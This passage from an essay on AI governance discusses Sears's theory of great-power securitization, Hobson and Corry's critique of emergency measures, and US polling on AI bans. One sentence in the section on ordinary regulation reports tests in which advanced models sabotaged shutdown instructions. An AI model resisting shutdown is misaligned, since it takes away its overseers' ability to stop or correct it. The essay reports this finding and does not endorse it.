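The disaster might also come too late. The forum post *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* summarizes a paper on nuclear weapons in the *European Journal of International Relations*. According to the paper, states built nuclear weapons and still have them partly because people disagreed, when the bomb was invented, about whether it was an existential threat that called for extraordinary measures. Its author thinks the same may be true of AI. If a disaster settled the disagreement only after armies and businesses had come to depend on AI, public alarm might no longer be enough to remove it.

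### Whether the public is the wrong audience

All these arguments assume that the public's consent matters. Political scientist Nathan Sears's doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto gives a reason to doubt this. Without a world government, the most powerful states decide together whether to treat something as a threat to everyone. Their leaders watch one another and listen to their own security officials, so public opinion in any one country has little effect on the decision.

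Sears asked why states keep failing to take extraordinary action against dangers to all of humanity. His abstract, reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, names three cases: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–46), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–72) and AI since 2014. He argued that the outcome depended mainly on whether the great powers reached a consensus or fell into rivalry. Consensus was possible when their leaders saw humanity as the thing to protect, but when they saw the nation that way, they feared a rival more than the shared danger.

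Three conditions affect which way leaders go:

- *The distribution of power.* If it is unstable, leaders worry more about falling behind. The United States and China both have this worry about AI.
- *Domestic securitizing actors.* What they want, and how much influence they have over the state's audiences, affects which account of the danger prevails.
- *Leaders' own beliefs about threats.* A president who thinks AI cannot destroy humanity has no reason to give up an advantage over China.

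In 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its own bombs only once controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. The Biological Weapons Convention did establish a ban, but it had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons program after joining. Great powers can therefore agree on a treaty that adds little safety.

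Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells apply Sears's theory to AI and give a clear example of the national story, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had founded an investment firm, argued that the United States must reach superintelligence before China does. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the essay as threat-based securitization with the "free world" as the referent object. Critics who draw on Sears object that such a story helps to cause the race it predicts. Once leaders believe that national survival depends on winning, no lead seems large enough to allow for caution, and each side suspects that the other's offer of restraint is a trick.

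These critics place more hope in communities of experts than in voters. Scientists who warned about the ozone layer and nuclear winter had some success in persuading governments that the danger was shared. But after 1945, many atomic scientists wanted international control and lost to people who put national security first. AI researchers have some advantages over the atomic scientists, since several have held government posts and the heads of leading companies have publicly accepted that AI could cause extinction.

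The general public has a role even in Sears's own theory, because domestic audiences are part of the second condition. American opinion also differs from the president's. Ortutay and Sanders report that slightly fewer than half of adults call competing with China an extremely or very important priority for the government, while many more say the same of keeping AI under human control. A president who wanted an agreement with China could point to that gap. Public alarm has helped before. In 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah after a nerve agent trial. The outcry added to the pressure for a review of chemical and biological weapons, and President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969.

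National self-interest may not be as great an obstacle as Sears thought, either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* presents a model in which governments accept a moratorium out of self-interest, but only if they believe that losing control of AI would harm them greatly.

Even so, Sears's main point holds for any measure that has to work worldwide. Another paper by Sears identified China, Russia and the United States as the three states with the capacity to destroy humanity. Their agreement would matter most, but China and Russia don't hold free national elections, so the public there has no reliable way to grant or refuse consent. The American public could at most authorize its own government's part in such a measure.

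Companies can also act without public consent, as Anthropic did when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

### Consent that should not count

A public might be able to make emergency measures possible without making them right. The argument starts from the premise that such measures remove some of the checks that let people correct a government's mistakes. It also relies on two doubts that Hobson and Corry raise about acting in humanity's name: no parliament represents everyone affected, and the emergency has no natural end. Given these premises, saying "yes" to a pollster is too little to justify such powers.

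Hobson and Corry come closest to this position. They were responding to a 2020 article in which Sears proposed "existential security", a security policy that would put the survival of humanity first. Sears assumed that the logic of protecting a state from a threat also applies to protecting humanity. Hobson and Corry doubt this, because that logic developed around sovereign states and the Cold War. Applying it to the whole planet may bring in the idea of a sovereign who decides what the emergency is and how to meet it, and states have often used violence in the name of humanity or civilization. As an example of where uncritical talk of security can lead, they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which considers worldwide surveillance as a way to stop people from using very destructive technologies. They do not say that every emergency measure would be wrong,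 but they ask who would define humanity and who would choose the means of protecting it.

Others think governments should concentrate on ordinary regulation of existing AI. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, along with little attention to infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They argue that such speculation is bad for the regulation that present harms require. Their evidence is more limited than their conclusion because they searched only two academic databases, in September 2024. They therefore missed later work, and much technical research on AI safety appears outside the journals those databases cover. Weak papers also don't show that the danger is small. By 2026, the AI Policy Institute could cite controlled tests in which advanced models had sabotaged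 instructions to shut down.

The opposing view is that ordinary regulation may be too slow or too weak if the danger is real. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, defends Sears's idea for nuclear weapons, arguing that a national security policy that lets civilization collapse fails by its own standard because the nation does not survive. This is a good reason to take humanity as the referent object. It is a weaker answer to the worry about who decides, although Lewis-Jones's remedy, better relations and "common security" among the great powers, does not require a global sovereign.

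Hobson and Corry's worries apply most strongly to measures that use extraordinary procedures, such as a decree with no end date. They apply less to a training ban that a legislature debates, enacts and can repeal, because the usual checks would remain and the ban's authority would come from the legislature's vote.

### Threat or risk

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also prefer ordinary politics. Their study of 25 texts helps clarify what the public may have agreed to. The texts came from American government bodies, technical organizations and experts, and the news outlets CNN and the *New York Times*. The researchers marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "threat" and "regulation", and counted how often pairs of codes occurred together.

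In their counts, risk language is linked to normal rules more clearly than threat language is to exceptional steps. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" 7 times. "Risk" was about three times as common overall, but regulation still appeared in a larger share of the passages on risk (about 6 percent) than of those on threats (2 percent). "Militarization" appeared in between 2 and 3 percent of both, and in about 7 percent of the passages coded "adversary". In these texts, a military response seems to be associated more with having a rival than with the word "threat", though one report that mentions China 696 times may have influenced this result.

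The Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction used threat language, but not all talk of catastrophe does. Statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, warn of existential risks to humanity and call for research and international governance without invoking extraordinary measures. A reader could agree with those statements entirely and still want nothing beyond normal rules.

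Most Americans appear to be in that position. Large majorities give answers that sound like acceptance of a threat when asked only about the danger, but they choose precautions when asked what to do. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* found that two-thirds of adults worried that advanced AI was likely to do significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. The condition about safeguards is typical of risk language, because it implies that safeguards could prevent the harm.

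Even when milder options were available, 21 percent of likely voters chose a ban on more powerful AI, and 30 percent of adults wanted development stopped until its safety could be evaluated. These people, who number in the tens of millions, come closest to accepting both the threat and an extraordinary remedy. But few of them press for it. If about 1 percent of voters based their vote on AI in November, and all of them wanted a ban, only about one in 20 of the ban's firmest supporters voted on the issue.
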